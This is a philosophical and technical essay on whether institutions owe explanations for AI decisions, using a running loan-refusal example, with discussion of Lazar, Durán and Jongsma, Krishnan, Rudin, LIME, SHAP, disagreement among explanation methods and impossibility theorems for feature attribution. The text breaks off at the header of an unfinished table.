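People rarely know everything that led to their own decisions. Coeckelbergh accepts that they don't give complete causal accounts, and thinks we should not ask more of people who use AI than of anyone else. They have to select what the affected person wants and needs to know, which makes the duty easier to fulfil but also vaguer. A loan officer might tell an applicant that the model is right about nine applicants in ten and that it scored her below the cut-off. Coeckelbergh would probably reject this reason, even though a human being gave it, because the officer still cannot say why the model scored her so low.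 But Coeckelbergh does not explain what an adequate reason would have to contain. It is also unclear whether anyone has enough control over such a system to be responsible for it.

### A duty to the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, thinks that people who govern by means of AI owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person they decide about. To govern, in Lazar's sense, is to settle, apply and enforce the norms by which an institution runs. Welfare agencies do this, and so do social media companies when they decide what users may post. The argument has four steps:

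1. People may govern others only if they follow proper procedures and the community has authorised them, unless some extremely valuable goal requires otherwise.
2. They do not meet these conditions unless reasonably competent members of the community can find out that they do.
3. Members can find this out only if those who govern can explain their decisions.
4. So those who govern owe the community explanations.

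The second step is the controversial one. Lazar supports it with the example of a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of whom it chose. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish that she did not drop. Lazar argues that the constable has no authority over her, because she cannot verify it. A sceptic could say that he has the authority but can't prove it. Even then, people in the town would have enough reason to want a record, because without one nobody could tell a constable from an impostor.

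Lazar mostly wants institutions to explain their procedure: which rules they applied, what evidence they used, whether they treated like cases alike, and who authorised the decision. This helps with the objection that humans cannot explain themselves either, since a court can show what procedure it followed without examining the judge's private motives. It also helps with gaming, since an agency with good reason to keep its methods from the people it decides about can explain them in confidence to elected representatives, as an army might. Lazar rejects the argument that a reliable system needs no explanation, because the same reasoning would excuse a wise dictator.

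Lazar argues that consent has little moral force when people have no reasonable alternative, even if companies can say that their customers agreed to the terms. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge (2021) instead understand informed consent as an assurance of trust, and argue that it already comes with a right to an explanation after the fact.

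Lazar's argument supports the refused applicant less than it supports a welfare claimant, because it isn't obvious that a single lender governs anyone. Even when an institution does govern, Lazar asks only that it be able to explain its decisions if called on, and it may do this by explaining the system as a whole.

### A true explanation of an unfair refusal

Suppose the lender now writes to tell the applicant that many past borrowers in her postcode defaulted, that this lowered her score from 45 to 20, and that the cut-off is 40. All of this is true, and nothing else affected the decision. Suppose also that most people in her postcode belong to an ethnic minority and that she has never missed a payment.

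The letter gives the decisive factor and the difference it made, so it answers the questions that Doshi-Velez and colleagues found people asking. It even helps the applicant plan, because she could move house, though Vaassen notes that for some people this would be harder than getting a better-paid job. Vredenburgh would also require the lender's reason for using postcodes, which is that they predict default. Vredenburgh says explicitly that such an explanation need not meet the standard of a public justification, one that every citizen should find reasonable. So the lender may have given the applicant every explanation it owes her and still have treated her unfairly.

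A letter explaining a refusal doesn't make the refusal right, but the person refused can learn from it exactly what to object to. People may need an explanation most when the decision was wrong, which is why Lazar does not limit the duty of explanation to cases where the explanation justifies the decision.

Conversely, suppose the lender refused her on good grounds but will not say what they were. Lazar thinks a person in this position often has no valid complaint of her own, although the public may have one. Vredenburgh and Coeckelbergh would disagree, and their view seems more convincing here, because she cannot know that the lender had good reasons until it gives them.

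### Publishing the design instead

Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò propose "design publicity", in which institutions publish the design of a system instead of explaining its individual outputs. The lender would publish the model's goal, the rules for using it, the measure of success and how well the model performs. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls's account of procedural justice. A criminal trial can be a just procedure even though courts sometimes convict innocent people, and a verdict is justified if the court followed the procedure. Likewise, if a model serves a justifiable goal well enough and the lender applies it consistently, each decision is justified, even if the prediction was wrong. People can check all this from the published information, so the lender need not explain why anyone scored 20.

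This proposal overlaps with the arguments for explanation, since Lazar is also concerned mainly with whole systems and Vredenburgh also asks for general rules and the reasons behind them. If the lender had to publish the fact that it uses postcodes, anybody could object, including people who had never applied for a loan. Design publicity also avoids the risk of giving the applicant a neat but false explanation of her score.

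However, publishing the model's performance is difficult because some of its mistakes can't be observed. Lazar points out that when a judge keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts another arrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. Similarly, the lender can report how many of its borrowers defaulted, but can only estimate how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

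Even with good figures, the applicant would not know whether the lender had her details right. A missed payment on her file might belong to someone with the same name. She would not know which of her circumstances to change before applying again. She also could not tell whether the model had made a mistake in her case because, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe, statistics about a system's overall performance cannot establish who was at fault in a particular decision.

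The lender could make up for some of this without explaining the model. It could show the applicant the data it held and correct any errors. It could also have a loan officer reconsider the application, which would satisfy Buijsman if the officer had her own grounds for the decision. If the officer relied only on the score of 20, the applicant would still not know whether she had been refused because of her debts or her postcode.

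## Whether accuracy can replace explanation

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to prioritise explanation over accuracy. If an opaque system is right more often than any system people can understand, refusing to use it means accepting more mistakes, which in a hospital could include missed tumours.

### Medicine that works without known mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. He thinks medicine is seldom like structural engineering, where engineers know most of the relevant causes and so can say why a bridge will bear a load. People who want medical AI to explain itself often expect doctors to have this kind of knowledge. But doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although why it works is still uncertain. They had good reason to use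 both drugs because they had seen them help.

Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. London concludes that where people know little about the underlying causes, careful testing is a better reason for trust than an explanation. A hospital that chose a less accurate program because its doctors could understand it would miss some diseases and give other patients needless tests.

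London thinks a program needs more than a good test score. He wants regulators to restrict each program to the tasks developers have tested it on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants developers to use data from varied settings and run trials comparing the program with current practice, and hospitals to keep checking its accuracy after they adopt it.

A well-known study of pneumonia is a problem for the view that accuracy can replace explanation. Researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which patients would die. The most accurate model, an opaque neural network, ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care could have denied it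 to some of the patients in most danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma.

London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die given the usual care, and that nobody had validated it for deciding who should get that care. This is true, but nobody could have spotted the problem from the network's accuracy on the records. A trial might have revealed it only after patients were harmed, whereas someone who could read the model could have found it beforehand. So even if testing matters most, knowing what a model has learned helps in deciding what to test.

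### What makes an algorithm reliable

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) ask what could justify a doctor in believing the output of a program she cannot inspect. One answer is a post-hoc explanation from a second program, but they object that she would then need a reason to believe that program, which may be just as opaque. The objection is weaker when the second program produces a short list of rules she can read, though she would still need to know whether the rules match what the first program does.

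Durán and Jongsma's answer is computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if it is a reliable process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine dose-AI, a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. If it is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that the dose it recommends is right. Durán and Jongsma say that this approach "makes no attempts to solve" opacity.

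The staff still need reasons to think that dose-AI is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take four indicators of reliability from Durán and Formanek's earlier work on computer simulations. The right-hand column applies them to dose-AI.

| Indicator | What it could involve for dose-AI |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing its answers with known solutions (verification) and with experimental data (validation) |
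| Robustness analysis | Checking that a recommended dose doesn't depend on some simplification in the model |
| History of implementations | Looking at how well similar programs, built by similar methods, have worked or failed |
| Expert knowledge | Having cancer specialists evaluate the program and its recommendations |

These indicators rule out some systems that score well on tests. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from pictures of their faces. Even if it did well on a technical test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure is not a good sign of criminality. But experts can reject a program for this reason only if they know what it relies on, which is much harder to tell when a lender's model combines hundreds of details than when the only input is a face. Durán and Jongsma suggest adding transparency to the list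 of indicators, and at one point call it necessary for establishing reliability. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it.

A program can also be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán and Jongsma mention Watson for Oncology, a system that advises on cancer treatment, which differed in reliability between a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity is a problem in medicine insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model generalises or for clinicians to make good decisions with machines.

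A reliable output also does not settle what a doctor should do. Suppose an algorithm detects a raised risk that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe. Another, also to be safe, waits for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both can believe the algorithm's result. Durán and Jongsma therefore hold that a justified belief in the result is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, the first being that believing a result is not enough to justify acting on it.

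### Krishnan's substitutes for interpretability

In 2020 Maya Krishnan argued that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it for the sake of something else. In Krishnan's view, people who call opacity the problem mistake the lack of one possible solution for the problem itself. Krishnan considers three purposes that interpretability might serve and, Buijsman reports, thinks people can achieve each by other means.

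One purpose of explanation is to justify relying on an output, and here Krishnan, like Durán and Jongsma, appeals to reliability. Another is to prevent discrimination. Krishnan points out that people can detect bias by comparing a system's outputs for different groups, and that engineers can reduce it without understanding the model. The last purpose is to reconcile a system's output with a person's conflicting judgement. Krishnan thinks knowing which features the system used is enough for this.

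The answer about discrimination is the most convincing. Martin Justin, in *Beyond Algorithms*, a collection edited by Strahovnik and Miklavčič (2025), gives the example of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found from its past predictions that it had given different risk levels to comparable defendants of different skin colours. They did this without explaining how the tool worked. However, such a comparison depends on first deciding who is comparable. If a lender's auditors compare only applicants from the same postcode, they will miss any discrimination that works through postcodes.

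The answer about conflicting judgements is weaker. If a radiologist learns that a program used a shadow on the scan and the patient's age, she still doesn't know whether it was right to classify the shadow as harmless.

### The shared premise about outcomes

Buijsman thinks London, Durán and Jongsma, and Krishnan all rely on the same idea, although none of them puts it this way. It gives roughly the following argument:

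1. A way of making decisions is justified if it leads to the right outcomes often enough.
2. The more accurate an AI system is, the more often using it will lead to the right outcomes.
3. So people may use a sufficiently accurate system even if nobody can explain its outputs.

"Right" can mean fair as well as correct, so the argument is compatible with Krishnan's checks on discrimination. Vredenburgh, Vaassen and Lazar would reject the first premise, because they think an institution can wrong people by how it decides, even when it decides well.

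The argument also matters less if people rarely have to choose between accuracy and explanation. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between them. Where a simple model predicts as well as an opaque one, a hospital can choose the simple model without losing accuracy.

### Do machines face a double standard?

Critics of the demand for explanations often add that people are opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues developed this objection in 2019, and Vojko Strahovnik sets out a version of it in *Beyond Algorithms*:

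1. Human decision-making is not properly transparent.
2. It would be wrong to hold AI to a higher standard than people unless some relevant difference justified it.
3. There is no such difference.
4. So people should not expect full transparency from AI.

Psychologists have found some support for the first premise. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes an experiment in which participants looked at two photographs and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to justify their choice. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

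Even if this argument works, it does not show that accuracy is enough. Zerilli and colleagues think machines' decisions should come with the kind of explanation people give each other, which cites reasons and leaves out the inner workings. By that standard, the lender need not describe its model's parameters to a refused applicant but should still give her reasons for the refusal.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard is sometimes right, because some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. One reason to agree is that machines can make mistakes nobody would expect from a person. Tesla's driving software, for example, mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, which made cars slow down on the motorway. Passengers can roughly predict when a human driver is likely to make mistakes, such as when she is tired, but few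 would have predicted this one.

Justin objects to a different step, in which Zerilli and colleagues compare some official decisions to everyday ones, such as whether to cook or eat out, which people can justify without describing what went on in their brains. Justin replies that choosing dinner hardly affects anyone else, but refusing someone parole affects their most basic rights, so it is reasonable to ask for a more detailed explanation of the refusal.

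Strahovnik accepts the second and third premises but thinks the first is too pessimistic. People respond to many reasons they are not conscious of when they decide, and can often state some of them when asked. A doctor who senses that a patient is seriously ill may later realise that his breathing worried her. On this view, she has recovered a reason that really influenced her, even if she cannot list every reason that did.

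### Reasons as commitments

Peters replies that even if people often misreport their reasons, giving a reason can lead them to act on it later. Suppose a recruiter tells an applicant that she rejected him for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with equally little experience, colleagues who know what she said will criticise her for inconsistency. She therefore has an incentive to make experience count in later decisions. Her explanation can then become a true account of how she decides, even if experience wasn't what moved her the first time.

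There is some evidence that people do this. In follow-ups to the photograph experiment, participants who had justified a face they had not chosen then chose it when they saw the same pair again. In another study, researchers misled people about how they had rated a political statement. Many accepted the false rating as their own, and the change in their attitude was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

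A program that explains an opaque model's outputs has no comparable effect on the model. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while the explanation program attributes the predictions to age. If age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the explanation will often fit the predictions, but it will remain false unless programmers notice and correct the error. Peters worries that people will trust such explanations too much, because they are used to explanations from people who can act on what they say.

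The evidence for Peters's view is limited. The experiments concerned faces and political opinions, not officials' decisions, and Peters knows of no study that compares how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. Peters also infers that people usually live up to their stated reasons from the fact that others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But a rejected applicant rarely sees enough of a recruiter's other decisions to make that accusation.

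An institution can also commit itself to an explanation that a machine produced. If the lender tells the applicant that her debts were the problem, it can promise to approve her once she has paid them off, even if it has to overrule the model. This promise would give her the assurance Peters values, but it would not show that her debts had lowered her score.

### An accurate system can lead to inaccurate decisions

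Buijsman grants the critics their first premise, that only outcomes matter, but disputes the second. In high-stakes settings, a system usually advises a person who makes the final decision, so the system's accuracy is different from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it.

In an invented example, a program and a radiologist both judge whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour. The program is right on 90 and the radiologist, working alone, on 80. Both are right on 74 and both are wrong on 4. They disagree on the other 22, of which the program gets 16 right and the radiologist 6.

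The program's accuracy is 90% however the radiologist uses it. If she always follows it, 90 of the final decisions will be right. If she follows it only when it is right, 96 will be, which would be perfect appropriate reliance. But if she overrules it whenever it is right and defers to it whenever it is wrong, only 74 will be right, fewer than she would get right alone.

In experiments, people have both ignored good advice from AI systems and followed bad advice. Buijsman argues that explanations should help with both problems. A radiologist who can see that a program has picked out the right features has a reason to defer to it, and one who can check its reasoning quickly is less likely to stop paying attention.

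But it is easier to show that accuracy is not enough than to show that explanations provide what accuracy lacks. Buijsman acknowledges that in most experiments the available explanations made little or no difference to people's decisions, and suggests this is because the explanations did not help people understand the system. A few studies offer more hopeful evidence, including some in which researchers designed explanations to make a particular task easier to check.

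Someone who cares only about outcomes could instead conclude that if the radiologist makes the program's results worse, the hospital should let the program decide alone and get 90 scans right. Buijsman accepts that there is no outcome-based argument against using an opaque system if it leads to better results despite these difficulties. So this part of the argument is strongest where a person has to make the final decision, because the law requires it or because the decision involves more than the program can take into account.

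### Improving decisions over time

Buijsman's other outcome-based argument is that a system that is accurate today could lead to worse results in the long run if its opacity makes mistakes harder to correct. Institutions let people challenge decisions and hold officials to account partly to reduce future mistakes.

An applicant can correct some errors just by seeing the data, such as a missed payment on her credit file that belongs to someone else. But suppose everything on the file is true, and the model lowered her score because she had recently closed two credit cards, which she did to avoid getting into debt. She has a good objection to the model counting the closures against her, but she can't raise it unless she knows that the model did this. She couldn't learn that from her file or from the model's overall accuracy.

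Buijsman considers a proposal by Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer that would let people suggest a different rule for decisions like theirs and test it against the system's rule. But with an opaque model, nobody knows exactly what the system's rule is. A rejected loan applicant could point to another model that would have approved her, but that alone would not be a reason for the lender to adopt it.

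Developers face a similar problem. They can learn something from patterns of error, and can easily guess why software might confuse a round, yellowish moon with a traffic light, but subtler mistakes are harder to diagnose. Buijsman thinks explanations could lead to more precise repairs, but admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, since developers can often do little except retrain the model on different data. They can do that without knowing exactly why the model went wrong, but they lose a way of predicting where else the same fault will appear.

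### Explaining the decision without the system

Buijsman would let institutions use opaque AI, but people should be able to explain the final decision, which they may be able to do without mentioning the AI system at all. Buijsman therefore advises against systems whose output is much the same as the decision itself, such as a program that diagnoses sepsis. A better program would suggest possible diagnoses and the tests that would help decide between them. The doctor could then explain her diagnosis using the test results, which she knows how to interpret.

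Another of Buijsman's examples comes from a health insurer, and a lender could adapt it as follows:

1. The model scores every application, and the lender automatically approves those that score 40 or more.
2. Staff regularly check a sample of the approvals to make sure the model is still accurate.
3. Every other application goes to a loan officer, who does not see the score and gets no help from AI.
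4. The officer approves or refuses the loan on grounds that she can state.

A human officer would now decide the case of the applicant who scored 20. If the officer refuses because the repayments would take half the applicant's income, she can dispute the figures or ask for a smaller loan. Nobody has to explain the score of 20, and the lender still saves time on the easy cases.

This arrangement depends on the officer's independence. She knows that every file on her desk fell below the cut-off, so she may start to treat that as a reason to refuse. The insurer in Buijsman's example tells its staff that these cases are complicated and need human attention, which may help.

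The model also still determines who has to satisfy an officer. Suppose a neighbour with the same income and debts scored 41 and got a loan without anyone looking at his file. The officer can explain why she refused the applicant, but not why the applicant was reviewed and the neighbour was not. If the model sends more people from one ethnic group for review, they will face a stricter test than everyone else, even if the officer has good grounds for every refusal. Buijsman says that approvals do not need to be contested, which is true for the people approved, but the people refused may have reason to ask about them. The lender would still have to compare how often the model approves different groups, as Krishnan recommends.

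### Where accuracy is defined

All these arguments assume that there is a fact about whether an output is right, but Robbins (2025) points out in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* that sometimes there isn't. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy can show whether it is right. Developers can do this for thousands of moles and work out how often the program is right. A mathematical proof that a computer can check would also be verifiable. Robbins adds the example of games, where a win can show that a strange move was good.

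No test of this kind exists for the claim that someone is the best candidate for a job. If the person does well, the company still doesn't know whether somebody it rejected would have done better. Members of a hiring committee may also reasonably disagree about what makes a candidate good. A developer could measure how often a program agrees with past committees, but that would only show how well it imitates them, including any prejudices they had. For outputs like this, the claim that accuracy matters more than explanation has no clear meaning until someone defends a standard for what counts as right.

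Robbins puts loan refusals in the same group, but they seem to fall somewhere in between. Whether a borrower repays is a matter of fact, so the lender can at least check its approvals. But whether a 15% risk of default is too high depends on what risks the lender should take, and the lender can't learn that from repayment records.

### Can explaining an output have ethical value?

Robbins also argues that post-hoc explanations of particular outputs never have ethical value. If people can verify an output, they already have the control that an explanation was supposed to give them. If they can't, they need to know which considerations the model used, and Robbins thinks they cannot reliably learn this from a post-hoc explanation. The model's patterns may have no equivalent in human language, so nobody can check whether the explanation is a good translation. Robbins compares this to asking an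 outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members.

The first half of this argument does not distinguish between outputs that people can check and outputs that they do check. Doctors may never biopsy a mole that a program classifies as harmless, and an explanation might help them decide which of these results to doubt. Checking can also come too late. Doctors will eventually learn whether the premature baby develops sepsis, but they must decide about antibiotics before then, and an explanation of the warning could help them if it were accurate.

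Robbins himself gives a case against the second half. If an explanation showed that race was important in a loan refusal, the loan officer could reject the output on ethical grounds. He replies that race would probably not be an input, and that the model could use proxies for it that nobody would recognise. But people would recognise some proxies. Suppose the explanation shows that the applicant's postcode lowered her score. The officer can rerun the model with a different postcode. If the score rises from 20 to 45, that confirms the postcode made the difference. Robbins's outside committee could not rerun the hiring process in this way.

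So such explanations can have ethical value, since this one would give the officer a reason to stop an unfair refusal. But Robbins is right that they can't guarantee a fair decision. The model might use some combination of name, job and length of residence as a proxy for race, and the officer could change one detail at a time without discovering it.

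## How explanations are produced and how far they can be trusted

A loan officer can test a model by changing the postcode on an application and running the model again. Most post-hoc methods automate experiments of this kind. A program feeds the model altered versions of a case, records the scores, and condenses them into a short statement, such as a list of the details that counted most. Different methods alter the case and condense the results in different ways, so they can explain the same refusal differently. A lender can avoid this problem by using a model that people can read.

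### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that institutions should use interpretable models whenever a decision can seriously affect someone's life. Developers make a model interpretable by restricting its form, for instance to a few rules, and the training procedure then looks for the best model of that form. One such procedure, CORELS, produced three if-then rules for predicting whether a US defendant would be arrested again. The rules use only age and the number of past crimes, yet Rudin reports that they are as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of these entries, more than half of all defendants will have at least one error in their files.

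Rudin rejects the common belief that readable models must predict less well, at least for tables of meaningful features such as income and debts, where simple and complex methods often do about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, performance differed by at most 1% between methods. The team made significant gains by interpreting its results, which helped it find and correct problems in the data. For images, Rudin claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. The case for readable models is therefore stronger in lending than in radiology, though a lender would still have to test such a model on its own records. It might also have to build the model itself, because companies that charge for each prediction have little reason to offer a three-rule model that anybody could apply without them.

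Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations usually rely on a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation were perfect, the lender could use it instead of the original, so an imitation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases. If it is right about nine applicants in ten, an applicant cannot tell whether it is right about her.

An imitation can also make the right predictions for the wrong reasons, as in Peters's example of a program that cites age when the system used ethnicity. Rudin thinks that ProPublica's journalists made the reverse mistake. They approximated COMPAS's scores with a simple formula that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race, although the link between race and the scores may come only from age and criminal history. Defendants could still object to the unequal scores, but they would need an argument that doesn't rely on COMPAS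 having used race.

These objections apply to explanations that imitate the model, and not every post-hoc explanation does. A lender might tell an applicant, "With the debts of a typical approved applicant, you would have scored 40." That can be exactly true of an opaque model, and the lender can check it by running the model once with those debts.

### Approximating the model around one case

A method called LIME, which dates from 2016, imitates the model only in the neighbourhood of one case. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe how it works. For the refused applicant, the steps would be roughly these:

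1. A program makes a large number of artificial applications by altering her details.
2. It runs the lender's model on each of them and records the scores.
3. It gives more weight to the applications that most resemble hers.
4. It finds the simple formula, a weighted sum of a few details, that best fits these scores.
5. It reports the weights in the formula as the explanation.

The lender might then tell her that, for applicants like her, each extra $1,000 of debt costs two points.

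Someone has to decide how close an application must be to count as similar, and the explanation depends on this choice, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. In the credit-scoring system that Winnie Taylor described, an applicant who has lived at her address for a year gets 30 points, the same as people who moved in a few months before or after her. If the explanation compares her only with them, length of residence has no weight. A wider comparison includes people who moved in within the last six months and got 39 points, so the weight becomes negative. If the comparison is wide enough to include many people who have stayed for eight years or more, the weight could become positive. The lender could report any of these weights as the effect of her length of residence.

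The formula also gives each detail a single weight, however much that detail changes and whatever the others are. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from Tim Miller, in which no fixed weights for legs and wings can describe how a person identifies an animal. She hears that it has six legs and four wings and concludes that it is a bee. She won't change her mind if it turns out to have three wings, since it could have lost one, but if it has two, it may be a fly. She will call it a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings.

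### Dividing the score among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee proposed another method, SHAP, which uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference person's score among the details of her application. It starts with the reference person's details, replaces them one at a time with the applicant's, and records how much the score changes at each step. The order of replacement can affect these changes, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

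Suppose that the lender's model uses only income and debts, and that the reference is a typical approved applicant who scores 50. The model gives these scores:

| Income | Debts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicant's | Approved applicant's | 50 |
| Refused applicant's | Approved applicant's | 40 |
| Approved applicant's | Refused applicant's | 45 |
| Refused applicant's | Refused applicant's | 20 |

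If the program replaces income first, the score falls by 10, from 50 to 40, and replacing the debts then lowers it by another 20. If it replaces the debts first, the score falls by 5, and replacing income then lowers it by another 25. Income's share is the average of −10 and −25, which is −17.5. The share for debts is the average of −20 and −5, which is −12.5. The two shares add up to −30, the whole difference between 50 and 20.

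For any number of details, the share of detail *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all the details, and *S* is any set of them that leaves out *i*. The value *v*(*S*) is the score when the details in *S* are the applicant's and the rest are the reference person's. In practice the reference is usually a group, and *v*(*S*) is an average over its members. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the details in *S* come before *i*. With two details it is always one half.

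Lundberg and Lee's case for SHAP is a proof that only these shares have three desirable properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the shares add up to the difference between the score and the reference score.
- **Missingness:** a detail that is absent from the case gets a share of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a detail contributes more, or the same, whatever the other details are, its share does not fall.

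LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three. But the proof assumes a particular way of leaving out a detail, which here means comparing the applicant with a particular reference. It does not show whom the lender should use as that reference.

The shares are also hard to calculate exactly. A model that uses 20 details has more than a million sets of them to consider, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample. The most widely used version of SHAP also combines details without checking that they fit together, which can produce people who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The model's scores for these people affect the explanation.

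### What the lender can choose to tell her

Now suppose the lender compares the applicant with a typical refused applicant, who scores 30. With her income and his debts the model gives 35, and with his income and her debts it gives 25. If the program replaces income first, the score rises by 5 and then falls by 15. If it replaces the debts first, the score falls by 5 and then by another 5. Averaging the changes over the two orders gives her income a share of 0 and her debts a share of −10.

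The model, the applicant and the refusal are the same as before, but the lender can now attribute her whole shortfall to her debts. When the lender compared her with an approved applicant, her income accounted for the larger share of the shortfall.

The lender could instead give her a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for her to get the loan. She would have scored 40 with the approved applicant's debts and 45 with his income, and either score meets the cut-off of 40. So the lender can truthfully tell her that lower debts would have got her the loan, or that a higher income would have. She might pay off a credit card if given the first explanation, but look for a better job if given the second.

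Bordt and colleagues think this freedom makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable when the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. Engineers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation they can find. But a lender knows that a refused applicant may use its explanation to contest the decision, so it has an incentive to choose one that is hard to dispute.

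In their 2022 experiments, Bordt and colleagues found that the same decision could be explained in many different ways. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, a common type of opaque model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the reference from one group to everyone shifted almost all the importance from one feature to the other. When they trained two models on the same credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one also worked for the other. They also trained one model to classify breast tumours with 96% accuracy and another of the same kind on random labels, and found the SHAP explanations of the two hard to tell apart.

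Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its output. An explanation can still be false, as it would be if the lender told the applicant that her income could not have changed the result. But the lender can choose among several true explanations, so it can mislead her without lying. With two details, it could avoid this by giving her all the scores in the table, but with 20 there would be far too many scores.

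They also argue that an auditor has no use for the lender's explanations. The auditor must be able to run the model to check them, and can then test directly whether it discriminates. This is convincing for auditors, but an applicant who can't run the model has only the letter to rely on.

### How often methods disagree

Even someone who wants the most revealing explanation may not know which method to use. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two of them almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan according to one method and against refusing it according to another.

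Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. For a neural network that classified defendants using seven features, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, when most pairs of methods listed the 11 most important words, they put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. LIME and SHAP did, however, largely agree about which regions of a photograph mattered.

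The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. LIME describes how the model behaves for details similar to the applicant's, whereas SHAP compares her with a reference that may be very different from her. But users need to know which method answers their question, and many do not. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, the person either chose for an arbitrary reason, such as preferring a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

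### What mathematicians have proved

Suppose the applicant knows the share SHAP assigns to her income and wants to know whether earning slightly more would raise her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that she cannot count on doing better than guessing unless she knows more about the model.

More exactly, suppose she uses some rule to infer from the shares whether earning more would raise or lower her score. Let *p* be her lowest chance of answering correctly across all models in which earning more would raise it, and let *q* be her lowest chance across all models in which earning more would lower it. Then *p* + *q* is at most 1. She could reach 1 by tossing a coin, which gives her a one-half chance of being right in each case.

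The theorem applies to every attribution method with two properties. First, the shares must add up to the difference between the score and the average reference score. Second, if a model only adds up separate effects, each feature's share must depend only on that feature's own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any of a fairly rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet.

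The proof uses the fact that these shares depend on the model's scores for details far from the applicant's. Earning a little more might raise her score under one model and lower it under another. A mathematician can change each model's scores near the reference, without changing those near her details, until her income has the same share in both, so someone who knows only the share cannot tell which model is scoring her.

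The lender's case shows that a share can be badly misleading. When the lender compared the applicant with a typical refused applicant, her income had a share of zero, even though raising her income to the approved applicant's level would have lifted her score from 20 to 45. The share was zero because her income raised the score with one set of debts and lowered it with another, and the two effects cancelled out.

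Attributions might be more reliable on real models than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to infer how changing a feature would affect the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images. The researchers recommend choosing a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. About 20,000 runs would be enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether a model is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark, provided its output cannot change too abruptly. The applicant's question about her income might need only a few runs, but she would need access to the model.

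Later work extended these limits to other kinds of explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) examines what someone can learn from an explanation that she did not already know from the output. The applicant knows that she scored 20, and perhaps what type of model the lender uses. Many models fit these facts but make different predictions about other people. An explanation is informative if, for some sample of other people, it rules out a pattern of predictions that was possible before.

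| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
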